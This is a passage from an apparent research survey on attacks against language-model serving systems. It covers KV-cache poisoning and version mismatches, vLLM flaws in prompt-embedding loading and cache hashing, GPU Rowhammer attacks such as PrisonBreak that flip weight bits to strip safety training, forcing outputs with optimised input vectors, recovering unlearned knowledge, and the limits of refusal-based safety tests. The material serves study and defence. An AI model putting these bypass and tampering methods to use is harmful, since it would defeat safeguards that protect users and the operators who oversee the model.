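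The same gap affected model updates. When a server with new weights loaded vectors computed with the old ones, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points for a model with half a billion parameters. For one with 32 billion, it fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Loading vectors from a version with more coarsely rounded weights changed the wording of many answers without measurably reducing accuracy. In SGLang, a mismatch in the cache's number format reduced accuracy on reasoning questions to zero.

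How often this happens depends on how a service distributes its requests. In a test designed to provoke the error, 83.5% of requests received vectors from the wrong version. The rate was 10% on four machines that shared the load evenly, and close to zero when each customer's requests kept going to the same machine. Exact-prefix reuse can therefore be secure in principle but insecure in a particular service's implementation. Song and colleagues studied accidental errors, so their results don't show that a customer could use such errors to choose another customer's answer.

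### How far these results are from a chosen text

The table sets out what each attacker could do and how much of the output they chose.

| Study | What the attacker does | What the attacker chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Damages cached keys | Nothing | Reading score falls from 77.4 to 7.2 |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Flips one cached bit | One of a few fixed answers | 97% to 100% |
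| Ganesh and colleagues | Overwrites recent cache | The new topic | 64 of 324 configurations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sends text to a shared service | A short wrong answer | About 90% with the same model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Uses a chat interface | A wrong option or a program flaw | 40% to 79% on the exact question, 16% to 46% on related ones |

Reversing a yes-or-no answer takes one bit of information, and choosing one of four options takes two. A wrong name of five tokens takes at most about 85 bits in Llama 3.1. Kuratov and colleagues recovered about 4,900 bits from a single input vector in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A short answer can still do serious harm, because a wrong drug name or a reversed verdict may be all the attacker wants. But forcing a short answer is weak evidence that the same attacker could dictate a paragraph.

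The counting limit applies to ordinary customers too. Zhang and colleagues used attacking texts of 32 tokens in their main tests, so with the passage and question fixed, those texts could not produce every output longer than 32 tokens. A longer text would raise this limit, but the attacker could still act only through real tokens and whatever traces they leave in the passage.

Ganesh and colleagues copied vectors from an ordinary conversation and did not look for ones that would produce particular words. An intruder who can write any numbers to the cache is not limited to copied vectors, so their topic shifts don't show the most that an intruder could achieve. In the exact-text experiments, the altered embeddings influenced later tokens through the keys and values that the model computed from them, so stored vectors can carry enough information to determine a long passage.

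### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to protect customers from one another is to give each a separate cache. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial services generally limit cache reuse to one organisation, workspace or account. vLLM lets an operator add a secret value, called a salt, to the hash, so that requests with different salts never match. Services adopted these limits mainly for privacy. A prompt that matches a cached one gets a faster response, so an attacker who shares the cache can time responses to test guesses about what someone else has typed. Separate caches also stop one customer's planted vectors from reaching another, but they don't protect colleagues who share an account or stop an intruder who can write to memory.

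Operators must also apply the separation to every cache, including those shared between machines. Song and colleagues found that vLLM's salt worked within one machine, but the shared caches they examined did not use it. An attacker on another machine could pick out a victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time by timing responses. The salt is also off by default. One commercial service they cite documents a cache shared by its whole fleet, with no separation between customer accounts.

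Separate caches slow a service down because it has to process common text again for every customer. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that full separation lengthened the wait for the first token by about 50% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% for DeepSeek-R1. Its own system, SafeKV, keeps only sensitive text separate, which reduced the extra wait to 12% and 34%. Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which separates only prefixes that several users reuse in a suspicious way. It achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% less delay than separating every user's cache.

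These compromises address leaks rather than planted answers. SafeKV relies on a detector to decide what is sensitive, and *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that nobody has tested the detector against an attacker who adapts to it. Even a perfect detector would leave public documents in the shared cache. If a service reused those documents at any position, they would be the passages HijackKV needs.

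Recomputing reused tokens targets the planted vectors themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of choosing which tokens to recompute. When the system recomputed 80% of the reused tokens, the attacker's chosen wrong answer still appeared 11.5% and 13% of the time with the two methods. The overhead was roughly three and a half times that of recomputing 20%. Recomputing every token would remove the attacker's influence but make storing the passage pointless. Another option is to process each document alone before storing it, so that no customer's text precedes it. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to systems that do this.

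They also suggest refusing to reuse a passage if recomputing part of it gives very different vectors. The threshold would be hard to set, since harmless changes of context already alter keys by about half. For stores of past reasoning, Zhu and colleagues propose checking all the text that shaped the cached vectors, including the parts the system throws away. This would add to the work of moderation, and they did not test it.

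Binding each cached entry to its context adds far less overhead when reuse already requires the text to match from the start. Song and colleagues added the adapter, the weight version, the number formats and the salt to the shared cache's identifier. This stopped all the unsafe reuse in their tests while still allowing requests with the same context to share. It changed the response time by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs, though the cache needs more storage when a service runs many versions. Position-independent reuse can't adopt this remedy in full, because including all the preceding text in the identifier would again limit reuse to matching prefixes.

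None of this detects vectors that change after the server has stored them. To catch such changes, Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum, a short code computed from the stored numbers that the server checks before each reuse. In their tests, it caught any single flipped bit, limited the damage to one batch of requests and had a negligible effect on speed. Error-correcting memory can also repair single flips, but Al Nahian and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10% on some graphics cards and attacks that get around it. A checksum would not stop HijackKV, because the server computes the misleading vectors and they don't change afterwards.

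## Vulnerabilities found in deployed serving software and hardware

The experiments assume that an attacker can write vectors into a running model or make it load the wrong ones. Some real systems have allowed this. vLLM can accept vectors from customers as an ordinary feature, and it has had security flaws in how it loads them and how it looks up cached data. Researchers have shown that on some graphics cards, one user can change memory belonging to another.

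### Services that accept vectors as input

A serving program normally receives text and looks up each token's embedding. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that skips the lookup. The customer sends a grid of numbers with one row per token position, and the model processes the rows as if they had come from its own embedding table, even if they don't match any token's embedding. In a chat message, the customer can put these rows before, after or between pieces of text.

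NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in NIM, the company's packaged serving software, where it works only through vLLM. NVIDIA's suggested uses include keeping the wording of sensitive prompts off the server and storing embeddings for recurring prompts.

With this option on, a customer has the same access that Schwinn and colleagues and Kuratov and colleagues had in their experiments. If the service runs an open-weight model, the customer can search for vectors on a private copy and then send them to the service. Rounding or sampling might still keep the service from reproducing a long text exactly. Only that customer receives the reply. The customer gains a way to send a request with no readable text, so a provider that screens prompts would have to rely on screening replies.

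Other people are at risk when an application passes on vectors it collected from another source. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* lists retrieval pipelines and media encoders as possible sources. Fort pointed out that whoever controls such a pipeline controls part of another person's input. If a system instead inserts documents as text, tampering with the search vectors changes only which document the model reads.

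vLLM apparently also accepts ready-made vectors for images, video and audio, according to *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, a forum answer that seems to come from a bot. That would bypass the encoder that normally converts a picture and give the sender free choice of the numbers at those positions.

vLLM's documentation tells operators to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users. The reason it gives is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, which is a separate problem from what well-formed vectors can make the model write.

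### A flaw in loading prompt embeddings

The warning about crashes followed a more serious problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, vLLM did not adequately check the embeddings that customers sent. Malformed embeddings could make the server write outside the memory set aside for them, which could crash the server and potentially let the sender run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1.

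The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes it as exploitable without logging in, although Red Hat's own score is based on an attacker with basic privileges. On a service that requires an account, any customer with access to the interface might therefore have been able to try it. The evidence that the flaw can cause a crash is stronger than the evidence that it lets attackers run code, which the records describe only as a possibility.

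Version 0.11.1 had only switched the feature off by default, according to a follow-up advisory from January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Attackers could still crash a server if its operator had switched the feature on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing checks. The follow-up got its own entry in June, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which covers every version from 0.10.2 until that fix. NIST's score for it counts only the loss of service, though the description still mentions possible memory corruption.

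The feature remains off unless the operator sets a flag when starting the server. According to the follow-up advisory, the first fix added that flag, but vLLM's older documentation already shows it. It is therefore unclear from these records whether servers that had never enabled the feature were exposed before version 0.11.1.

Upgrading repairs the memory flaw but does not change the prompt embeddings feature, so an operator who enables it still gives customers control over the embeddings in their own requests. The flaw might have given a customer control of the whole server, including other people's requests, through a route unrelated to how language models respond to vectors.

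### A cache lookup that attackers could predict

An earlier flaw in vLLM more closely resembles the laboratory attacks on stored attention vectors. vLLM's prefix cache relies on different texts having different hashes. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, it computed these hashes with Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made the results easier to predict. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could look for a different prompt with the same hash and send it first. The server would then answer another user's request for the original prompt with vectors computed from the attacker's text.

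The danger came from deliberate hash collisions. Accidental ones were too rare to be a practical concern. Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* reprints the maintainers' advisory, which estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the flaw in early 2025.

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10 because the attack is complicated and its expected effect is small. The score is reasonable, since the flaw gave an attacker limited control. The planted vectors came from real tokens, so the victim's model would in effect have read the attacker's text in place of part of the victim's. The attacker also needed a text with a matching hash, which restricted the wording. The record mentions interference with responses but no case in which anyone obtained a chosen reply.

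Even so, the flaw let one customer affect the vectors used to generate another's answer without breaking into the server. It worked through exact-prefix reuse, which Zhang and colleagues consider secure when the software matches prefixes correctly.

All these records concern vLLM, so they don't show how safe other serving programs are. Flaws in vLLM can affect products that include it. For example, the follow-up entry on prompt embeddings lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected.

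### Memory faults on graphics cards

Serving software usually keeps a model's weights, activations and KV cache in graphics card memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and their bits flip. Write permissions do not prevent this, because the program never writes to the neighbouring cells.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip memory bits with Rowhammer on an NVIDIA graphics card, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. Their paper, *GPUHammer*, reports up to eight bit flips. SecurityWeek reports that a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

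*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) used bit flips to weaken the safety training of language models. When the attacker could choose any bits in the weights, 5 to 25 flips made ten open models comply with 80% to 98% of harmful requests. Rowhammer can reach far fewer bits on an A6000 GPU, but using just two vulnerable memory locations, the attack still made five models comply with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. The attacker and the victim shared the GPU, and its error correction was off. This attack is behaviour forcing, and it affects everyone who uses that copy of the model because the flips change the weights.

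In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained much broader access to the same kind of card. They flipped bits in its page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. Their program could then read and write the memory of every other program on the card. They copied weights from a running language-model server. They also changed one instruction in a shared mathematical library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%, and used the card to gain administrator control of the host computer.

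The researchers did not demonstrate altering a language model's activations or KV cache, but the same access would cover both. Activations would be hard to hit because they exist so briefly. When the researchers tried to copy a secret key that stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, they succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. KV cache entries and weights are easier targets because the entries can last for a whole conversation and the weights for as long as the server runs.

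GPUBreach works only if error correction is off. Error correction repairs single bit flips and detects double ones. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this protection by producing 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks. They tested the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards. With error correction on, they crashed the A6000 about once an hour. They also gained administrator control of the host after about four days of preparation.

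The same attack flipped no bits on several other cards, including the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090 and the A30. The A30 uses HBM, the stacked memory found in most cards built for large models. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA also saw no flips on cards with HBM2e, a newer version. So the danger has been demonstrated only for models on workstation cards, which some cloud services rent out. The negative results are weaker evidence than the successful attacks, because the researchers designed their access patterns around the memory in the cards where bits flipped. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its cards may be affected.

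### What altering vectors adds for an intruder

An attacker who can run code inside the serving program can replace the reply directly, so they have little reason to alter vectors. The replacement can be any length, requires no search and works equally well under random sampling. The attacker can also read customers' prompts and may be able to copy the model. Administrator control of the host, which the GPUBreach and GPUThor attacks obtained, gives at least as much power.

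Vectors are more useful to an intruder who can write only to a graphics card's memory, but even then there could be an easier option. The model's chosen tokens often pass through this memory as numbers, and overwriting one at the right moment would change the reply directly. Stored keys and values stay in place longer, so an intruder who can't time a change that precisely might prefer to target them. A flaw like CVE-2025-25183 gives an attacker even less choice, because it lets them influence only what the cache returns.

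An intruder may also want a false reply to pass as the model's own. If a protected program signs each reply as it leaves, altering the vectors before the program signs the reply would produce a false reply with a valid signature, whereas changing the text afterwards would invalidate the signature. Logs inside the program would also show the model generating the false reply.

Some intruders might want the model to answer requests they can't predict, so a fixed replacement text wouldn't help them. An intruder who can change only a few bits could instead weaken the model's refusals, as Coalson and colleagues did. With full control, an intruder could also get answers by sending the requests to another model.

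### Protecting the machine

NVIDIA published guidance on GPUThor in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, summarises. NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction and the IOMMU, which limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The guidance has no CVE number, so an operator who tracks only those numbers could miss it.

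Error correction and the IOMMU give only partial protection. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable models of card with error correction off by default. Turning it on takes up about 6% of the card's memory and slows the card down. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that can take over the whole machine only when the IOMMU is off. But GPUBreach succeeded with it on, because NVIDIA's driver trusted data that the card had written to the memory they share. One of the GPUThor routes to administrator control also worked with both protections on, though it relied on a triple flip that the researchers found only once on that card.

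Confidential computing adds two protections, attestation and encrypted memory. In attestation, the hardware measures the software a server loads and signs the result, so a customer can check that the server is running the expected program and model. Attestation doesn't show that the program is free of flaws, so a server running a version of vLLM with CVE-2025-62164 could have passed the check. A measurement taken at startup also doesn't cover later changes to the cache or activations.

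Encrypted memory makes it harder for an outsider to choose the values stored in it. If someone flips a bit in encrypted data, the data usually decrypts to unpredictable values, which could ruin a reply but would rarely produce a particular one. Detecting the change requires an integrity check in addition to encryption. Lin, Yan and colleagues say such checks on page tables would stop their attack completely, but they list the attack's effect under confidential computing as unknown. Neither attestation nor encryption restricts customers who send vectors through an interface the operator has enabled, because the server treats those vectors as legitimate input.

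### Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory

None of these vulnerability records or papers documents a confirmed attack of this kind on a real service. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) includes a February 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed exploitation of the cache flaw as "none". Cybersecurity Help's *Buffer overflow in vLLM* (2025) listed no public exploit for the flaw in loading embeddings as of January 2026. The GPUThor researchers attacked only cards they owned or had rented.

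Those two assessments are now many months old, and real attacks could be hard to recognise. A crashed server is obvious, but most users would mistake a wrong answer from a planted cache entry for an ordinary model error.

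## What a forced text shows about what a model knows

Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 years earlier, so the model cannot have learned the sentence. Forcing a model to produce a text therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the model had learned it.

The sentence was one of 45 targets. Twenty were newspaper sentences from 2025, 7 to 37 words long, and 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. GPT-2 produced all of them, and the search took about ten seconds per token. Jiang and Haghtalab set the input vector at every position, so GPT-2 was not continuing from its own words as it would in a chat.

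Copyright disputes often cite a model's ability to reproduce a passage from a protected work. Suppose a publisher shows a court that a model can output a page of a novel. If the publisher searched for input vectors that produce that page, the output doesn't show that the model memorized the page, because the same method could have worked for a novel published after the model was trained. Similarly, someone who forces a model to emit their own phone number hasn't shown that the model memorized the number.

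An ordinary prompt that doesn't contain the passage, such as the novel's opening lines, gives much better evidence. Jiang and Haghtalab warn mainly about inputs outside normal use. Even with an ordinary prompt, though, a model can continue a text exactly without having seen that particular document. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists completions that follow a pattern or common knowledge, such as a run of calendar dates and a list of US presidents with their terms of office.

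### Counting the information in the input

The newspaper result is less surprising when the input is measured in bits, because each GPT-2 vector has enough bits to encode hundreds of tokens but was used to produce only one.

A single vector can also be enough for a long text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues got 792 tokens of random words from one such vector. At about 17 bits per token, that text takes at most about 13,400 bits to specify. The vector had room for nearly five times that much and could have carried the whole text by itself, so the result gives no reason to think that any of the text was stored in the weights.

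The same count can also show that a text was stored in the model's weights. Suppose the input can carry *I* bits and a random text takes *S* bits to specify. There are at most 2^*I* possible inputs, so if *I* is smaller than *S*, the chance that any of them produces that text by accident is at most 2^(*I*−*S*). In Llama 3.1, a five-token prompt holds about 85 bits and a random string of 100 tokens takes about 1,697, so the chance that some five-token prompt would produce the string by accident is at most about one in 10⁴⁸⁵. If one did produce it, the string was almost certainly in the weights.

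A vector's capacity doesn't show how much of a text the vector actually supplied. Kuratov and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing old books with newer fan fiction. The comparison is clearest for the Pythia models, whose public training data includes the books. Pythia-1.4B reproduced up to 160 tokens of the books and up to 192 tokens of the fan fiction, one step apart on the scale of lengths tested. Having trained on a text gave the model no measurable advantage. The model may not have memorised the books, but a test that gives the same result for seen and unseen text can't be used to distinguish them.

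### The compression test

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this kind of accounting into a definition of memorisation. They search for the shortest prompt that makes a model emit a given text exactly under greedy decoding, then compute

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

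A passage from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. In one example, adding two tokens to a request for a famous quotation was enough to make a Llama 2 chat model give a particular 16-word quotation.

The test gave sensible results on Pythia-1.4B. It classed 47% of famous quotations as memorised, but only 11% of paraphrases of them. It never classed as memorised any random strings or sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, which were too recent to be in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that optimised prompts can elicit those texts too, but the prompts they found were never shorter than the texts themselves.

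For random strings, the counting argument explains this result, since a prompt token can carry no more information than a random output token. The argument is weaker for ordinary prose, because a token from a book carries only about 3 bits of surprise for Llama-3.1-8B, while a prompt token can carry 17. A perfect search might therefore find a short prompt for a passage the model had never seen. Existing searches seem far from able to do this. In Fort's experiments on a very small model, forcing one token required swapping about eight tokens.

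A stricter threshold would leave a margin for better searches, which could find shorter prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest requiring a higher ratio than an ordinary text-compression program achieves, and many fewer passages pass that test. They also exclude texts that follow a rule, because a short prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" has a very long answer. Failing to find a short prompt is weak evidence that none exists, since the search may have missed one.

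The definition covers only prompts made of tokens. If one freely chosen vector counted as one token, the 1,568 tokens of new fan fiction that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced would have a ratio of 1,568, and the test would class the text as memorised even though the model was never trained on it. Measuring the vector in bits avoids this error because the vector has room for more than twice as many tokens as it produced, which puts the ratio below 1.

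Short secrets are harder to test this way. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to specify, and two prompt tokens can hold 34, so if the search targets the number, even a two-token prompt could have supplied it. A test for private data therefore needs to keep the secret out of the search.

### Questions about facts a model was trained to forget

Schwinn and colleagues did this with models that had gone through unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a published version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with simple answers, such as the name of the village near Hogwarts. As in their attack on refusals, they searched for altered embeddings that would make the model begin with an agreeable sentence, in this case one that did not contain the answer. They then checked whether the right answer appeared in what the model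 wrote next.

| Model and method | Answers checked per question | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked directly | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, altered embedding | 100 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, altered embedding, text read from every layer | 100 per layer | 30.9% |
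| Unlearned model, embeddings and sampling combined | More than 100 | 38.2% |

The search had no access to the answers, so it could not have encoded them in the vector. Two other results support this. A vector found using a quarter of the questions still worked on 28.6% of the others, and 20 altered vectors did worse than one, although they could have held 20 times as much information.

Sampling many random answers to the same question, which needs no access to the model's internals, did nearly as well as altering the embeddings. The altered embeddings mainly made each try more likely to be right. Answers that followed the agreeable opening were right 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for single answers from plain sampling. *Leak@k* (2025) also tested repeated sampling on several sets of facts and concluded that unlearned models had not forgotten them.

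The original model had one try at each question and the attacks had at least 100, so the 38.2% isn't comparable with the 34.5%, and the table doesn't show that the attacks recovered everything the original model knew. Using the answer key to pick the right answer out of 100 can also supply up to 6.6 bits of information per question. Lucky guesses probably don't explain names like "Hogsmeade", but Schwinn and colleagues did not give the same number of tries to a model that had never been trained on the books.

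Schwarzschild and colleagues made a fairer comparison by attacking Llama 2 before and after the same kind of unlearning. They used ordinary tokens, and their targets also contained no information about the answers. They elicited 57% of the answers before unlearning and 50% after. The unlearned model also answered simple questions about the books when asked in Russian. Translating a question adds no information about the answer, so these answers are good evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

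The second test by Schwinn and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on it, then used two methods to make the model unlearn 1% of it. They measured how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the overlap was 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other. With altered embeddings, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.54. These numbers are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter results, since an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong. The original Llama 2 had not been trained on these invented authors, so running the same attack on it would have shown how much of the overlap came from guessing.

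### Whether the tests put the information back

Chen, Szyller and colleagues reply directly to this work in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Using the same two sets of questions, they report that a strong enough auditor can elicit any information from a model with altered embeddings. This is a decisive objection to any audit whose search targets the answer itself, but a weaker one if the search targets only an agreeable opening.

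Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, make a broader case that tests of forgetting can reteach what they are meant to detect. One of their targets is an attack by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues placed 100 optimised tokens before each question of a multiple-choice test, and the model got nearly 55% right. The test has almost 1,300 questions with four options each, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers took about 1,430 bits. The 100 tokens could hold about 1,500. In principle, the prompt could have contained the answer key. (A guesser gets a quarter of the questions right anyway, so the key would need even less room.)

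But the search used fewer than ten of the questions, and a prompt can't contain answers that the search had no access to. One possible leak is that the search also pushed the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues show that the prompt had enough room for the answers, but not that it contained them.

They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted to the answers, then used seven questions to find a prompt for that model. The same prompt raised the score of the version not trained on the test from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt might also have helped the model use biology it already knew or pick answer letters better. Repeating the experiment with invented facts would help separate these explanations.

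The form of a question affects how much usable knowledge a model appears to have kept. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

Tests that train the model further have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released before TOFU existed, and trained it on some multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its score on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it could not have remembered facts it had never seen. They attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. They treat the questions as about different people, but the set has ten questions per author, so some of the gain may have come from authors who appeared in both the training and the test questions.

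Other results are harder to explain as reteaching. Feng and colleagues cite a second experiment by Łucki and colleagues, in which training a model on five examples of material it was supposed to keep raised its score on the biology test from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't supply hundreds of unrelated answers, but they could restore the model's ability to answer questions of that type.

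Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test to address this objection. They gave the attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten, then tested the model on others that nobody could guess from them. Training on the first group brought back 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This is strong evidence that the methods they tested mostly hid the facts instead of removing them. They also found signs that facts added in a late round of training, as in TOFU, are easier to unlearn robustly than facts from the main training. Making a model forget TOFU's invented authors may therefore be weak evidence that the same method can remove hazardous biology.

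### Controls for a sound study

An experimenter who forces a model to emit an exact text should run the same search on random strings of similar length. If the search succeeds on those too, forcing the original text shows only that the input could carry enough information to produce it. Jiang and Haghtalab included random text in their tests, as did Kuratov and colleagues, so readers can avoid mistaking their results for evidence of memorization.

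A search meant to find out what a model knows should have no access to the answers. It can target an agreeable opening instead, and splitting the questions into two groups, as Schwinn and colleagues did, guards against a vector that fits only the questions used to find it. The answers can also leak in through later choices. In the sampling test, the share of questions answered ranged from 7.3% to 27.8% depending on the temperature, and Schwinn and colleagues chose the best temperature using the same questions they reported results on.

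The experimenter should also count the information supplied. Feng and colleagues propose that every study state an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information an attacker may add. Such a budget should cover the prompt or vectors, any examples used for further training, and the number of answers checked. The limit that matters for forcing an exact text is how much information the input can hold, but a search run without the answers is limited by how much information about them it can gain. For example, one Llama 2 vector has more than enough room for the answers to all 55 Harry Potter questions, but the search for that vector was run without them.

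The remaining control is a model that was never trained on the fact, because an optimised prompt can supply the answer itself. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is \[MASK\]*, found that optimised input vectors let a model predict an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard test. They then asked whether some of those facts came from the examples used to optimise the vectors. According to *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, optimised prompts can even get correct answers from models with random weights, which have learned no facts. This can happen when the prompt learns which answers are common. If many people in a test were born in London, a prompt that always produces "London" will get some of them right.

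The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the relevant facts, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this is computationally infeasible for modern large models. Retraining is possible for small models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, to see whether the model would still complete them. For larger models, experimenters can instead use invented facts or texts that appeared after training ended. They should run the same attack on the comparison model, with the same number of tries, and count only the amount by which the tested model does better as evidence of knowledge.

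## Whether safety tests that look only at outputs still mean anything

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that, because of their theorem, people should be cautious about drawing conclusions from outputs alone, especially when inputs can be manipulated in ways that normal use doesn't allow. If, for any output, some set of input vectors makes a model produce it, then the claim that the model never produces X is false for anyone who can set those vectors.

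The claim that a model cannot produce a given text was false even without the theorem. Someone who holds the weights can train the model to recite the text, and under random sampling every text has some small probability. A refusal test never supported that claim, because it measures only how often a model gave harmful answers to a particular set of prompts. Researchers disagree about what else follows from the result. Some say it remains valid for the kind of access the testers had, while others say testers need access to the model's internals. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own, which is a reason to filter outputs as well. A developer can accept all three positions, but they lead to different tests.

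### Testing a model through the access its users have

Users of an ordinary chatbot can only type text, so Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. They want benchmarks to report steering and prompting results separately instead of combining them into one measure of vulnerability. Their clearest example is the Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training, which complied with none of 572 harmful requests when asked plainly but with 91% under steering. A company that offered this model through a text box could reasonably cite the first figure, but it would have to cite the second if it published the weights.

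Mishra and colleagues' proof covers only exact internal states, so it doesn't make steering results irrelevant to hosted models. They accept that some jailbreak prompts may work as well as steering without resembling it.

Even for plain requests, zero failures in 572 leaves some uncertainty. If the requests were a random sample of what users send, a true failure rate of 0.5% would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20. Attackers also retry and keep whatever works, so their requests are not a random sample. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. A refusal score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state what access they had and how hard they tried.

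Testing through the ordinary interface covers the whole product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos is for vetted customers. Anthropic tested one or the other depending on the question, and noted which. Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, an improvement that a test of the weights alone would have missed.

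### What testers gain from internal access

A black-box test can find failures, but it can't prove that none exist. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

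With black-box access, testers can run fixed sets of questions, write attacks by hand and search for prompts by trial and error. White-box access also lets them follow gradients, perturb activations, study the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

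Some researchers argue that white-box tests help even when users can only type text, because some failures are easier to find in a model's activations than by searching through prompts. Much of their evidence comes from image models, where models that resist attacks on their internal representations also tend to resist attacks on the input.

Casper and colleagues also hope that studying a model's internals could show that it lacks some ability. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters conservative and liberal users differently. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence against different treatment than any number of sample conversations. The injectivity theorem makes this standard very hard to meet. Different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so some classifier could in principle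 separate any given set of prompts. In practice, an auditor could show only that the information is hard to read, which is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Developers may object that giving auditors access to a model's internals could leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests without letting the auditor copy the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

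### How well tampering predicts other failures

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on a model's internals reveal weaknesses that prompts miss. They used eight unlearning methods to make Llama-3-8B forget hazardous biology, and saved eight versions at different stages of training with each method. They also included one version published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

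Che and colleagues attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering, changed the model's internals. One perturbed embeddings, one perturbed activations, one removed the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one on unrelated Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it would bring out knowledge the model had instead of dictating answers. They cite Fort's work as the reason for this precaution.

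The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the original model and four of the unlearned models answered correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
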